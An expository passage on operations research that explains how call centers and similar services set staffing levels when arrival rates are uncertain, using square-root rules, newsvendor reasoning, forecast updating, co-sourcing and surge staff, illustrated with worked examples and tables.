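Steckley and colleagues note that financial contracts often depend on results in short periods. A company that pays a call center based on each hour's results would care about the bad hours, which don't show up in a long-run average.

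### An unknown constant rate and a rate that varies

Λ can represent either a constant rate that the planner does not know or a rate that varies from day to day, and the two call for different responses. When a company launches a new product, the number of support calls may be steady from the first day, but the planner does not yet know whether the load will be 90 or 110. In an established service, the planner may know from years of records that the load is 90 on half the days and 110 on the other half, but not which it will be tomorrow. Steckley and colleagues analyze only varying rates, and warn that the right measure of long-run performance may be different if the rate is constant but unknown.

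Under the normal approximation, 22 percent of the requests handled by the established service's team of 113 have to wait in the course of a year. At the new service, the figure will be either 1 percent or 39 percent, and it will be the same every year. Before the launch, the planner can calculate an expected figure of 20 percent, not weighted by the number of requests, but the service will never perform at that level.

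More data quickly removes the uncertainty about the new product. With five-minute calls, a load of 90 means 1,080 calls an hour and a load of 110 means 1,320. The Poisson standard deviation is about 35, so one hour's count would almost always show which load is correct. The planner can then correct the number of staff permanently.

At the established service, more data improves the estimate of the average but barely improves the forecast for a particular day. Suppose daily rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percent. After 25 days, the planner knows the average to within about 2 percent, and the forecast error for the next day has a standard deviation of 10.2 percent. Thousands more days of data would reduce that only to 10 percent. To do better, the planner needs information about the day itself, such as a scheduled mailing or the number of calls in the first hour.

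Most real forecasts involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the balance between them depends on when the planner has to decide. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* (2026) models each shift as having a constant arrival rate, which the manager does not know when setting the base staff in advance but learns just before the shift begins.

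## How many staff to schedule when the rate is uncertain

*Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (Koçağa, Armony and Ward, 2014) describes how a schedule fixed in advance can lead to either idle staff or long waits that make many callers hang up. If nobody can join later in the day, the manager can only choose how likely each result is. The manager can set a target for waiting and widen the margin of the square-root rule until the service meets it, or compare the cost of an idle person with the cost of a missing one.

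### Adding the rate variance to the margin

The square-root rule adds β standard deviations of the number of busy staff to the offered load. When the rate is random, the variance of that number is the Poisson variance plus the rate variance, so the rule becomes

staff = R + β√(R + v²R²)

where R is the average load and v is the relative standard deviation of the rate. With v = 0 this is the ordinary square-root rule.

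This example uses β = 1.28, for a 10 percent chance of waiting, and a rate whose standard deviation is 10 percent of its mean. At a load of 100, the standard deviation of the number of busy staff is 14.1, and the rule gives 118.1, which rounds up to 119 staff. At a load of 1,000, the standard deviation is 104.9, and the rule gives 1,135 staff. The last column of the table shows the chance of waiting, under the normal approximation, if the manager ignores the uncertainty in the rate and uses the Poisson number.

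| Average load | Staff for Poisson arrivals | Staff when the rate varies by 10 percent | Chance of waiting with the Poisson number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 113 | 119 | 18 percent |
| 1,000 | 1,041 | 1,135 | 35 percent |
| 10,000 | 10,128 | 11,287 | 45 percent |

The small center is 6 people short, or 6 percent of its load, and the center with a load of 1,000 is 94 short, or 9 percent. A busy day raises the load by the same percentage in a center of any size. The larger center has the larger relative error because its margin for Poisson variation is 4 percent of its load, compared with 13 percent in the small center. The small center's margin also covers many of its busy days.

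Like the original rule's numbers, the new ones are slightly too low because requests that find everybody busy stay in the system. If daily rates follow a normal distribution and each day's rate lasts long enough for the queue to settle, Erlang C gives an average chance of waiting between 13 and 15 percent for both 119 and 1,135 staff. The shortfall is about as small as it was for Poisson arrivals.

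### How fast the margin grows with the load

The table assumes that the rate varies by 10 percent at every size of center. Maman and colleagues use a model in which the relative variation can shrink as the service grows. Let λ be the average number of arrivals per handling time, so that λ is also the average load. The random rate is

Λ = λ + λ^c X

where X is a random quantity with a mean of zero and a distribution that does not depend on λ. The exponent c determines how fast the rate's standard deviation grows with the load. The Poisson standard deviation always grows as the square root of λ, so the required margin depends on whether c is above or below one half.

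| Exponent c | Margin | Growth of the margin when the load grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | Proportional to the square root of the load | 10 times |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Proportional to the load to the power c | 40 times for c = 0.8 |
| 1 | Proportional to the load | 100 times |

If c is below one half, the rate variance becomes negligible in a large service and the ordinary square-root rule is enough. If c is one half, both variances grow in proportion to the load, so the margin is still proportional to the square root of the load, but with a larger constant. If c is 1, a service of any size needs the same percentage margin.

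For exponents c between one half and 1, Maman and colleagues set the staff at λ + βλ^c and proved that, as the load grows, the chance of waiting approaches the probability that X exceeds β. Poisson variation becomes negligible in this limit, so on any given day either almost everyone waits or almost nobody does. A 10 percent chance of waiting then means that almost everyone waits on about one day in ten.

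In their results, the share of callers who hang up is approximately the average amount by which X exceeds β (counted as zero when it does not), divided by the number of staff to the power 1 − c. Suppose the load is 1,000, c is 0.8 and X has a standard normal distribution. The rate then has a standard deviation of 251, and β = 1.28 gives about 1,322 staff. Roughly 10 percent of callers wait, but only about 1 percent hang up, because the staff can serve most callers even on days when there are too many to serve them all.

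Maman and colleagues recommend that managers estimate c and the standard deviation of X from a regression on past counts, check that a gamma distribution fits the rate, and then use the theorem. At 1,000 expected calls per half-hour, their two fitted lines for the Israeli bank imply a standard deviation of 18 or 22 percent of the mean rate. If calls last five minutes, the load is 167. Keeping the chance of waiting at 10 percent then takes 208 or 218 staff when the Poisson variance is included, compared with 184 if the rate were known. A manager who can predict seasonal changes would need fewer staff.

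### A staffing rule based on Taylor's law

Hong and colleagues derive a similar rule, which they call the alpha safety rule, from a rate that drifts during the day and keeps returning to its average. They write the exponent of Taylor's law as α + 1. Because a standard deviation is the square root of a variance, the margin grows with the load to the power (α + 1)/2, which corresponds to Maman and colleagues' c. The rule becomes the square-root rule at α = 0 and approaches a linear rule as α nears 1.

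For New York's 311 line, α is 0.21 and the margin grows as the load to the power 0.605. If the load grows 100-fold, the margin must grow about 16-fold, compared with 10-fold under the square-root rule and 100-fold under a linear rule. This prediction again assumes that new customers raise the variance in the same way that a busier hour does.

The exponent gives only the growth of the margin. Its size also depends on how much the rate varies at present and how long an unusual rate lasts. With exponential handling times and α above zero, Hong and colleagues' basic formula is equivalent to

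staff = R + β × S × √[μ / (μ + κ)]

Here S is the standard deviation of the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time, μ is the number of requests one person can finish per hour, and κ is the speed at which the rate returns to its average. S grows as the load raised to the power (α + 1)/2. If the rate takes much longer to return to its average than a request takes to handle, the last factor is close to 1. If the rate returns quickly, the factor is smaller, because high and low rates partly cancel while a request is in progress.

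The basic formula gives too few staff because it omits the Poisson variance, which becomes relatively small in a large service, and treats staff as unlimited, so that no queue forms. Hong and colleagues therefore also give a refined rule with the same exponent but a larger constant. To find the constant, they simulate a center with a trial value, raise the value if too many requests wait, lower it if too few do, and repeat. This takes about ten minutes on a personal computer. They assume, but have not yet proved, that one constant gives the same chance of waiting at every large size.

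### Simulations and the 311 test

In the simulations, requests took ten minutes on average and the target was a 5 percent chance of waiting. The rate's standard deviation was 32 percent of its mean at 150 requests an hour and 16 percent at 2,400. The table gives the number of staff under each rule, with the approximate resulting chance of waiting in brackets.

| Rule | Load of 25 | Load of 100 | Load of 400 |
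|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, Poisson arrivals | 34 (30 percent) | 117 (40 percent) | 433 (50 percent) |
| Linear | 36 (20 percent) | 141 (10 percent) | 564 (near 0) |
| Refined alpha | 42 (5 percent) | 147 (5 percent) | 532 (5 percent) |

The square-root rule does worse as the center grows, as in the earlier calculation for loads of 100 and 1,000. The linear rule starts with too few staff and ends with too many, because it keeps the percentage margin set for a small center. The basic alpha rule gives 38, 137 and 504 staff, and more than 5 percent of requests wait.

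These simulations favor the alpha rules in two ways. Hong and colleagues generated the arrivals from their own model. They also gave the alpha rules the true parameters, but fitted the competing models to simulated data from a smaller center with 100 requests an hour.

One competing method also used a margin that grows as a power of the load, but it assumed that each day's rate stays constant. At a load of 400 it gave 468 staff, and about a quarter of requests had to wait. Hong and colleagues attribute this understaffing to the fitted exponent. Their simulated rate drifts during the day, so the numbers of requests in hours far apart are only weakly related. A model with one constant rate per day can match that weak relation only by underestimating how much the rate varies. A manager with the right type of formula can therefore still schedule too few people if the model misrepresents how long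 busy spells last.

Another experiment compared this constant-rate model with one whose rate drifts but whose margin grows only as the square root of the load. The drifting model came closer to the target at every size when α was 0.1 and the drift was fast, while the constant-rate model came closer at every size when α was 0.8 and the drift was slow. Neither was close, since between 32 and 66 percent of requests waited when the target was 5 percent.

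Hong and colleagues tested the rule on real arrivals, using calls to the 311 line in 2017. They estimated α and the drift from night-time calls between January and May, then set the staff for every half-hour of 96 weekdays between July and November. This tested whether a rule learned from low call volumes at night also works at high volumes during the day. Because the records contain no call durations, Hong and colleagues assumed that durations had a mean and a standard deviation of ten minutes.

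The square-root rule left far too many callers waiting. The linear rule scheduled too few staff at night and too many during the day. The refined alpha rule stayed near the 5 percent target for most of the day and did better at night than in the daytime. With a 15 percent target, it scheduled too many staff between 6:00 and 9:00 and clearly too few between 16:00 and 20:00. Call volumes change quickly at those times, but the method assumes a constant average rate within each half-hour.

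Hong and colleagues then used a lower estimate of the rate in the early morning and a higher one in the late afternoon, which brought waiting much closer to the target. They chose this correction after seeing where the rule had failed on the same 96 days, so those days are not an independent test of it.

The January to May 311 calls support the power law, but they support a rate that changes during the day far more strongly. The models were compared using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters; a difference above 10 is strong evidence for the model with the lower score. Their model scored about 19,000 points lower than the constant-rate version, but only 19 points lower than the version with a drifting rate and no power law.

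### Balancing idle staff against shortages

A target such as 5 percent doesn't account for the cost of waiting. In *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models*, Harrison and Zeevi (2005) instead weigh personnel costs against penalties for callers who hang up. In *Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism*, Whitt (2006) maximizes the expected net return, which includes the benefit of calls served and the costs of staff, waiting and hang-ups. Bassamboo and colleagues show how such an approach reduces to the newsvendor problem, a standard problem in inventory theory.

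A manager who treats requests as a steady flow of work, without Poisson fluctuations, must schedule staff without knowing the load, much as a newsvendor must buy papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. The newsvendor loses the purchase price of each unsold paper and loses a sale for each paper he is short. Similarly, some staff are idle if the load is below their number, while any load above it goes undone and those callers eventually hang up.

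The solution comes from considering one more person. That person costs one staff hour every hour, whatever the load, but prevents a shortage only when the load exceeds the number already on duty. If an hour of shortage costs five times as much as a staff hour, the extra person is worth hiring as long as the chance of a shortage is above one in five. The manager should therefore stop at the 80th percentile of the load, the level that the load stays below on 80 percent of days. In general,

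chance of a shortage = cost of a staff hour / cost of an hour of shortage

In Bassamboo and colleagues' model, being one person short for an hour incurs a cost for each caller that person could have served. This cost is the penalty for the caller hanging up plus the cost of the caller's wait beforehand.

If uncertainty about the rate makes the load normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, the 80th percentile is about 1,084. If a shortage costs 20 times as much as a staff hour, the manager should schedule for the 95th percentile, about 1,164. If it costs only twice as much, the manager should schedule for the median, 1,000, with no margin.

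The next table gives the average cost per hour for different numbers of staff when a shortage costs five times a staff hour. The unit is the cost of one staff hour.

| Staff | Days with a shortage | Average shortage over all days | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 percent | 40 people | 1,199 |
| 1,041 | 34 percent | 23 people | 1,155 |
| 1,084 | 20 percent | 11 people | 1,140 |
| 1,135 | 9 percent | 4 people | 1,155 |

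A manager who knew each day's load in advance would pay 1,000 on average, so uncertainty costs at least 140. Scheduling the square-root number of 1,041 staff raises the cost of uncertainty to 155, and so does scheduling 1,135. Between these two staffing levels, the total cost changes by little more than 1 percent. Bassamboo and colleagues found a similarly flat cost curve and proved that a deviation on the scale of the square root of the load does little harm when the rate is very uncertain. Managers therefore have some room to adjust the number to suit shift patterns and training.

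Whitt's model also treats the share of scheduled staff who come to work as random. If 10 percent are absent on average, a service that needs 1,084 people has to schedule about 1,204, and usually more if absence varies from day to day.

### When a manager can ignore Poisson variation

The newsvendor solution leaves out the variation that Erlang designed his formulas to handle. Bassamboo and colleagues compared its answer with the best possible number of staff, which they found by calculating the exact cost for many staffing levels. In the next table, the average load is 150, all rates within a fixed range are equally likely, and a shortage costs four times as much as a staff hour.

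| Relative standard deviation of the rate | Best number of staff | Newsvendor number | Extra cost of the newsvendor number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.7 percent | 224 | 225 | 0.0 percent |
| 9.6 percent | 165 | 162 | 0.2 percent |
| 5.8 percent | 162 | 157 | 0.7 percent |
| 1.9 percent | 161 | 152 | 2.4 percent |
| 0 | 161 | 150 | 3.5 percent |

The newsvendor number is very accurate when the relative standard deviation is above 1 divided by the square root of the load, which is about 8 percent here. Below that threshold, a square-root margin can reduce the cost further. For a load of 1,000 the threshold is about 3 percent, so a service with a 10 percent standard deviation is well above it.

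The method works because Poisson variation rarely changes the outcome of a day. With 1,084 staff and a load of 950, idle staff can handle a few dozen extra requests. With a load of 1,250, staff are constantly busy with or without those requests. Poisson variation adds a noticeable cost only on days when the load is close to the number of staff, within roughly the square root of the load.

If the load grows a hundredfold while the relative standard deviation of the rate stays the same, the Poisson fluctuations and their cost are ten times as large on a day when load and staff nearly match. But such a day is only a tenth as likely, because the range of possible loads is a hundred times as wide while the fluctuations are only ten times as large. The two effects cancel, so the expected extra cost stays about the same however large the service becomes. Bassamboo and colleagues proved that this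 extra cost is at most proportional to 1 divided by the relative standard deviation of the rate.

When the rate is known exactly, load and staff nearly match every day. The newsvendor number is then the load, and the extra cost grows with the square root of the load. In their calculations, the extra cost rose from 1.96 to 3.39, in the same units as the other costs, when a known load increased from 75 to 300. When the rate had a relative standard deviation of 19 percent, the extra cost fell from 0.07 to 0.007 over the same increase in average load.

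If callers are willing to wait, on average, as long as the average call takes, the number of people in the system is the same as with unlimited staff, so the Poisson variance can be added back into the calculation. At a load of 1,000, this raises the number of staff from 1,084 to 1,088. At a load of 100, where Poisson variation and uncertainty about the rate contribute equally, it raises the number from 108 to 112, a much larger part of the margin above the load.

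Bassamboo and colleagues also simulated handling times and patience that do not follow exponential distributions. The extra cost was at most 0.2 percent when the rate's relative standard deviation was 9.6 percent or more. All these results assume that callers hang up and that the queue has reached its long-run level. If nobody withdraws a request, the work left over from a shortage stays in the queue, and a busy day costs more the longer it lasts.

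### Estimating the leftover work

*Robust heavy-traffic approximations for service systems facing overdispersed demand* studies a service in which unfinished work carries over. It divides time into equal periods. Each period brings a random amount of new work and the staff can complete a fixed amount, so

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + new work − capacity

or zero if this is negative. New work follows the gamma version of the mixed Poisson model, and capacity is the mean plus β standard deviations of the work that arrives in a period.

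As the service grows, the backlog divided by this standard deviation approaches a limit that depends only on β. This confirms that the standard deviation, including the rate variance, is the right unit for the margin. The manager can also estimate the average backlog by multiplying the standard deviation by a number calculated from β. This estimate is too low, especially for a well-staffed service, because it treats new work as normally distributed. A gamma distribution is skewed, so very busy periods are more common than under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

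The refined approximation corrects both parts of the estimate. It replaces the standard deviation with a larger value, approximately

standard deviation + β × (dispersion ratio − 1)

and it replaces β with a slightly smaller value. In the example with a capacity of 500 below, the mean is 383 and the dispersion ratio is about 35. The correction raises the standard deviation from 116 to about 151 and hardly changes β. The table gives the average backlog for β = 1 and a standard deviation equal to the mean to the power 0.8.

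| Capacity per period | Exact average backlog | Simple estimate | Refined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 19.9 | 14.7 | 19.2 |

The simple estimate is 26 to 39 percent too low, while the refined estimate is within 4 percent of the exact value. When the service has almost no margin (β = 0.1), both estimates are within about 4 percent. The refinement is therefore most useful to a manager with a comfortable margin who wants to know how much work will still be left over.

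The model treats the rates in successive periods as independent, so an average period usually follows a busy one and the backlog can shrink. If an unusually high rate lasts for several periods, as it does at the Israeli bank, the backlog keeps growing and even the refined estimate is too low.

### Average targets and daily targets

A manager who wants at most 10 percent of requests to wait must also decide whether this applies to the average over many days or to most individual days. For the average target, the manager adds β standard deviations of the total variation, as before. To meet the target on nine days in ten, the manager applies the ordinary square-root rule to the 90th percentile of the load. With a mean load of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, the 90th percentile is 1,128, and the rule gives 1,128 + 1.28 × 33.6, or 1,172 staff.

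| Average load | Target for at most 10 percent waiting | Staff | Average share waiting | Days that meet the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | On average | 119 | 10 percent | 72 percent |
| 100 | On nine days in ten | 127 | 3 percent | 90 percent |
| 1,000 | On average | 1,135 | 10 percent | 82 percent |
| 1,000 | On nine days in ten | 1,172 | 5 percent | 90 percent |

These figures use the normal approximation and count each day equally. With 1,135 staff, the load exceeds the number of staff on about one day in 11, and on those days the queue keeps growing. With 1,172 staff, this happens on about one day in 23.

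The average target is suitable if a late answer does no more harm on a busy day than on a quiet one. The daily target suits a service whose customers or contracts judge each day separately. It requires 37 more people at a load of 1,000, and it doesn't limit how bad the days that miss it can be, since each counts as one failure whether 11 percent of requests wait or all of them do.

### Surges beyond the quantile

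The newsvendor solution also changes little when rare surges are possible. Suppose the load usually has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 100, but one day in 200 it jumps to 3,000. If a shortage costs five times as much as a staff hour, the manager again staffs to the 80th percentile of the load. The surge days raise that percentile only from 1,084 to about 1,086, so on a surge day the service is short by more than 1,900 people. Surge days nearly double the average shortage, from 11 people to 21.

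The size of the surge does not affect the answer either. If the load rose to 30,000 instead of 3,000, the 80th percentile would still be 1,086, because a percentile depends on how often the load exceeds a level and not on how far.

A margin based on the standard deviation grows with the size of the surge, but not in a useful way. With surges to 3,000, the mean load is 1,010 and the standard deviation is about 176, so β = 1.28 gives 1,235 staff. With surges to 30,000, the same β gives about 3,770. Most of those staff would have nothing to do on 199 days out of 200, and on the remaining day they could handle only an eighth of the work.

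Past data may not show that surges occur. If each day independently has a 1 in 200 chance of a surge, there is a 37 percent chance that 200 days of records contain none. A normal distribution fitted to days without surges would put a load of 3,000 at 20 standard deviations above the mean, making it seem practically impossible. Bassamboo and colleagues assume that the manager knows the distribution of the rate, and note that estimating it from data adds another source of error.

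Under the newsvendor model's assumptions, however, not scheduling staff for the surge is correct. Someone hired only for surge days is idle on 199 days out of 200, so hiring them is justified only if an hour of shortage costs at least 200 times as much as a staff hour.

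## Correcting the forecast and adding staff during the day

Paying people to be ready for rare busy days is expensive, so a manager may prefer to add staff when a day turns out to be busy. This works only if the number of requests so far helps predict the number still to come and the extra staff can start in time.

### Why a busy morning predicts a busy afternoon

Counts in different periods of the same day are usually correlated. Avramidis, Deslauriers and L'Ecuyer treat this correlation as a basic feature that a model of call center arrivals should reproduce. In the simplest model, a single random factor scales the rate for the whole day. Avramidis and colleagues also developed more flexible models that allow other patterns of correlation.

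Morning and afternoon call counts are more strongly correlated in services with more calls. Suppose a service expects 1,000 calls in each half of the day, and the daily factor that scales both has a standard deviation of 10 percent. Each count then has a variance of 1,000 from Poisson variation and 10,000 from the daily factor. The two halves share only the variation from the daily factor, so their correlation is 10,000 / 11,000, or 0.91. With 100 calls expected in each half, both variances are 100 and the correlation is 0.5. A small service's morning count predicts its afternoon count less well because more of the variation is due to chance.

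The correlation is lower if busy spells often end before the afternoon. Suppose it is 0.6 for the service with 1,000 calls in each half of the day. The daily total then has a standard deviation of 188 calls, compared with 148 if the halves were independent, because forecast errors in the two halves tend to be in the same direction.

Overly busy mornings and afternoons also coincide more often when the two halves of the day are positively correlated. If each half has a 10 percent chance of being too busy for its staff, both are too busy on 1 percent of days if they are independent and on about 4 percent if their correlation is 0.6. On those days, staff start the afternoon with work left over from the morning and then fall further behind.

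### Updating the afternoon forecast

The same correlation lets the manager correct the afternoon forecast at midday. If ρ is the correlation, the best correction proportional to the morning's error is

revised forecast = original forecast + ρ × (s₂ / s₁) × (morning count − morning forecast)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the morning and afternoon counts. In the example they are equal. If 1,200 calls arrive in the morning, 20 percent above the forecast, the revised forecast for the afternoon is 1,000 + 0.6 × 200, or 1,120. Raising it by the full 20 percent would be too much, because part of the morning's excess was chance and part of it may not last.

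The update also reduces the uncertainty that remains, by a factor of √(1 − ρ²).

| Correlation | Revised afternoon forecast | Standard deviation of the afternoon count after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 105 |
| 0.3 | 1,060 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 1,120 | 84 |
| 0.9 | 1,180 | 46 |

A correlation of 0.6 may sound high, but it leaves four-fifths of the original standard deviation.

To turn the update into a number of staff, suppose the afternoon lasts four hours and calls take 24 minutes on average, which gives an expected load of 100. A schedule fixed in advance needs 119 people for a 10 percent chance of waiting, as calculated earlier. After the morning, the variance of the afternoon rate is about 40 percent smaller, and the same rule gives these numbers:

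| Morning count | Expected afternoon load | Afternoon staff |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 88 | 104 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 117 |
| 1,200 | 112 | 129 |

The manager uses only two fewer people on an average day, but the service benefits more from having ten more people after a busy morning and 15 fewer after a quiet one.

### Rates that drift back to their average

In many services, a busy morning predicts demand at 1 p.m. better than at 5 p.m. because the effect wears off. A single factor for the whole day doesn't account for this. *Staffing many-server queues with autoregressive inputs* (Sun and Liu, 2020) gives several examples of temporary rises, including calls after a firm sends letters to its customers or runs a promotion on social media, and calls to an emergency line after a power outage. Callers who redial can also make one busy period follow another.

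Sun and Liu use a rate λ that changes continuously according to the equation

dλ = κ(m − λ)dt + σ√λ dB

Here m is the long-run average rate, and B is Brownian motion, a standard model of continuous random movement. The first term pulls the rate back towards its average at speed κ. The second term adds random changes whose size depends on σ and the current rate. Zhang and colleagues used the same process in their study of the US bank.

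The equation shows how long an observation of the request rate remains useful. Over a time t, the expected deviation from the average is multiplied by e^(−κt). If the rate is 20 percent above average now and κ is 1 per hour, the manager should expect it to be 7 percent above average in one hour and 1 percent above in three, so staff who need three hours to arrive can expect an almost ordinary workload. If κ is 0.1 per hour, the manager should expect the rate to be 18 percent above average in one hour and 15 percent above in three.

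Nobody observes the rate directly, so Sun and Liu propose an iterative method for estimating m, κ and σ. It starts with trial values and works out which rates are likely given those values and the observed counts. It then chooses new values that fit those rates, and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

For a schedule fixed in advance, they found that the drifting rate requires a larger constant in the square-root rule. The formula is simplest when callers are willing to wait, on average, as long as an average call takes:

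staff = R + β√(R × [1 + σ²/(2κ(μ + κ))])

where μ is again the number of requests that one person can finish per hour. As in Hong and colleagues' rule, a fast return to the average makes the extra term small. If κ and μ are both 1 and σ is 2, the variance of the number of busy staff is twice the Poisson variance.

Sun and Liu simulated this case without hang-ups, solving an equation numerically to find the constant. They targeted a 30 percent chance of waiting.

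| Average load | Staff for Poisson arrivals | Chance of waiting | Staff with drift included | Chance of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 48 percent | 26 | 32 percent |
| 100 | 109 | 45 percent | 112 | 34 percent |
| 500 | 519 | 46 percent | 527 | 32 percent |

At a load of 500, adding eight people removes most of the excess waiting. The correction is this small because, in this model, the relative standard deviation of the rate falls from 32 percent at a load of 20 to 6 percent at 500. When Sun and Liu set σ to 0.2, the two rules gave the same staffing levels.

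The rate in this model changes smoothly, so the model suits gradual rises better than sudden jumps. Sun and Liu also recommend their formula for services that cannot change their staffing at short notice, and leave the use of updated forecasts to future research.

### A staffing rule for dependent hours

Heemskerk and colleagues divide the day into time slots, such as hours, and let the arrival rate in each slot depend on the slots before it. They tested the model on arrivals at an Israeli emergency department over 224 weeks between 1999 and 2003. On average, the department received 325 patients a day, and each stayed 109 minutes. The variance of the hourly counts was greater than the sum of the variances of their two half-hour counts, which indicates that arrivals in consecutive half-hours were positively correlated.

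In Heemskerk and colleagues' model, each hour has its own random draw with a mean of 1. The rate in an hour is the usual rate for that time multiplied by a weighted average of the current draw and the previous I draws, where each step back in time multiplies the weight by α. The planner needs the average count for each hour, the distribution of handling times, I, α and the variance of the draws. Heemskerk and colleagues choose the last three so that the model's variances and covariances match those of the recorded counts as closely as possible.

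Each weekday was fitted separately. For Sundays, the busiest day, a model with overdispersion but independent hours reduced the squared error of the fit by 20 percent compared with a Poisson model. Adding one earlier hour to the model reduced the error by 39 percent, five hours by 63 percent and ten hours by 66 percent. Dependence between hours therefore accounts for more of the improvement than overdispersion does.

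With ten earlier hours, the fitted values imply that the hourly rate has a standard deviation of 12 percent. The correlation between the rates of consecutive hours is 0.81, and it falls to 0.32 for hours five apart. The counts are much less correlated than the rates, because Poisson variation is large in a small department. For two consecutive hours with 30 expected patients each, the correlation between the counts is only 0.24. If 36 patients come in the first hour, the manager should raise the forecast for the second by between one and two patients. If a service expects 1,000 requests an hour and has the same variation in its rate, it should raise its next forecast by about 150 after an hour with 200 more requests than expected.

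The staffing calculation has three steps:

1. For each earlier hour, multiply the expected arrivals by the share of them who would still be in service if nobody had to wait. The sum is the expected number of busy staff, M.
2. Calculate the variance V of that number. It equals M plus the variance that comes from the random rates. Neighboring hours share draws, so their deviations tend to add up instead of canceling.
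3. Schedule M + β√V staff.

Heemskerk and colleagues then used the fitted values to simulate the department on Sundays, with targets of 1, 5 and 10 percent for the chance of waiting. Each patient occupied one server for the whole stay, so the servers resembled beds more than nurses. The chance of waiting was fairly stable for most of the day but rose to about twice the target around noon. The load increases steeply at that time, and the rule ignores patients who are already waiting.

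Their correction increases the margin just before the variance rises and reduces it before the variance falls. They multiply β√V in each hour by a power of the ratio of the next hour's variance to the current hour's. This moves staff towards the late morning and changes the daily total by only two or three. The chance of waiting became much steadier but still exceeded the target, so the manager would also have to raise β. The simulated arrivals came from the same model as the rule, so the test doesn't show how much worse the rule would perform if the model were wrong.

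In another of their simulations, with a load of 35 and a 10 percent target, the rule gave 46 staff when each hour had a single, independent draw, and 45 when each hour's rate averaged six draws, which made the hours dependent. Staffing fell because averaging six draws also cuts the variance of the hourly rate to a sixth. Dependence partly offset that cut, so the variance that the random rate adds to the number of busy staff fell only by about half, from 30 to 14. If the hourly rate varied equally in both cases, dependence would nearly triple that added variance, and the service would need 50 staff instead of 46.

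### Including known events in the forecast

The morning's count helps only a manager who can still change the number of staff that day, while known events such as billing cycles can help much earlier. In *Workload forecasting for a call center*, Aldor-Noiman, Feigin and Mandelbaum (2009) studied an Israeli telecom company that needed forecasts about ten days ahead for its weekly schedules. The company complained mainly that its existing forecasts ignored billing cycles.

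Customers may call about a bill when they receive the letter with their charges or when the bank later debits their account. The model in *Workload forecasting for a call center* therefore estimates one effect on the expected number of calls for the two working days when letters arrive and another for the day of the debit. The remaining variation follows a mixed Poisson model. Aldor-Noiman and colleagues found that, during most hours of the day, the forecasts could be as precise as the square-root rule requires.

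A calendar can help a planner match staff to the load. Suppose the load is 1,200 on the one day in five when bills arrive and 950 on all other days. The average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 100. A planner who doesn't know the billing dates would apply the earlier rule for a rate that varies by 10 percent and schedule 1,135 staff every day. That is too few for the billing days and far too many for the others.

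A planner who knows the dates needs only the ordinary Poisson margin and schedules 1,245 staff on billing days and 990 on other days. The average is 1,041, or 94 fewer than before, and the service meets its target on both kinds of day. In a real service, known events would explain only part of the variation, and the planner would still need a margin for the rest. The same approach works for any event with a known date, such as a price change or a product launch, if the planner can estimate from past data how many requests it will bring.

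### Sending excess calls to an outside provider

Even a good forecast leaves some days with too few staff. Koçağa and colleagues study a company that can send individual calls to an outside provider, an arrangement called co-sourcing. The company must decide how many of its own staff to schedule before it knows the day's arrival rate, often at least a week ahead. Once it knows the rate, it decides for each call whether to handle it in-house or pay the provider a fixed fee to take it.

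The best choice depends on three costs: the company's own staff time for an average call, the provider's fee, and the loss when a caller hangs up. If staff time costs at least as much as the lower of the other two, the company should have no staff of its own. If the fee is at least as high as the loss from a hang-up, it should never send calls to the provider. It should use both only when staff time costs less than the fee and the fee is less than the loss from a hang-up.

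Even then, the company shouldn't send out every call that arrives when all staff are busy. A caller in a short queue will probably reach an agent soon, which saves the fee, but a caller in a long queue is more likely to hang up. The best policy is therefore to keep calls until the number of callers waiting or being served reaches a threshold, and to send out new calls while it remains there.

Koçağa and colleagues propose a policy that is easier to calculate than the exact optimum. It sets the staff at

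staff = R + β√R

but chooses β to minimize the expected cost over all possible arrival rates, including the provider's fees. When the rate is very uncertain, β itself becomes large, so the margin can grow far beyond the ordinary square-root margin. After the rate becomes known, the threshold is the number of staff plus a multiple of the square root of that day's load.

They proved that the policy is nearly optimal for large services when the standard deviation of the rate is on the scale of the square root of its mean. In the numerical tests, the provider's fee was ten times the cost of staff time for an average call, and a hang-up cost five times the fee. All rates within the stated range were equally likely.

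| Average load | Range of the load | Best number of staff | Number under the policy | Extra cost of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 to 12 | 16 | 15 | 0.47 percent |
| 100 | 90 to 110 | 121 | 121 | 0.014 percent |
| 400 | 380 to 420 | 443 | 442 | 0.004 percent |
| 1,600 | 1,560 to 1,640 | 1,685 | 1,684 | 0.001 percent |

The policy's cost usually stayed within 0.1 percent of the lowest possible cost when uncertainty increased, staff costs changed or the distribution of rates was asymmetric. The policy took seconds to calculate, compared with several hours for the exact solution in large systems.

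Two simpler policies did badly in some cases. One ignored uncertainty about the rate and became expensive when the rate varied widely. The other, the newsvendor rule, ignored Poisson variation, so for loads between 90 and 110 it gave 108 staff, 13 fewer than the best number.

All these results assume the provider can take any number of calls at the same fee. Koçağa and colleagues justify this by supposing the provider has ample capacity or serves so many clients that one company's calls make little difference. They do not know how well the policy would work with a provider whose capacity is limited. The assumption is most doubtful when a surge affects several of the provider's clients at once, because those clients would all send out calls in the same hour.

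### Base and surge staff

A service can do the same with its own workforce by scheduling base staff well in advance and adding surge staff, at a higher price, when it has a better forecast. A hospital, for example, could schedule some nurses weeks ahead and call in others shortly before a shift. *Two-Stage Staffing with Random Arrival Rate* models this kind of schedule.

The newsvendor argument gives the number of base staff. One more base nurse costs a full shift on every day and saves the cost of a surge nurse only on days when the load exceeds the base staff. The manager should therefore stop where

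chance of needing surge staff = cost of a base hour / cost of a surge hour

If a surge hour costs 1.5 times as much as a base hour, the service should set base staffing low enough that it needs surge staff on two days out of three. The earlier rule for a fixed schedule was very different, because an expensive shortage justified a high margin.

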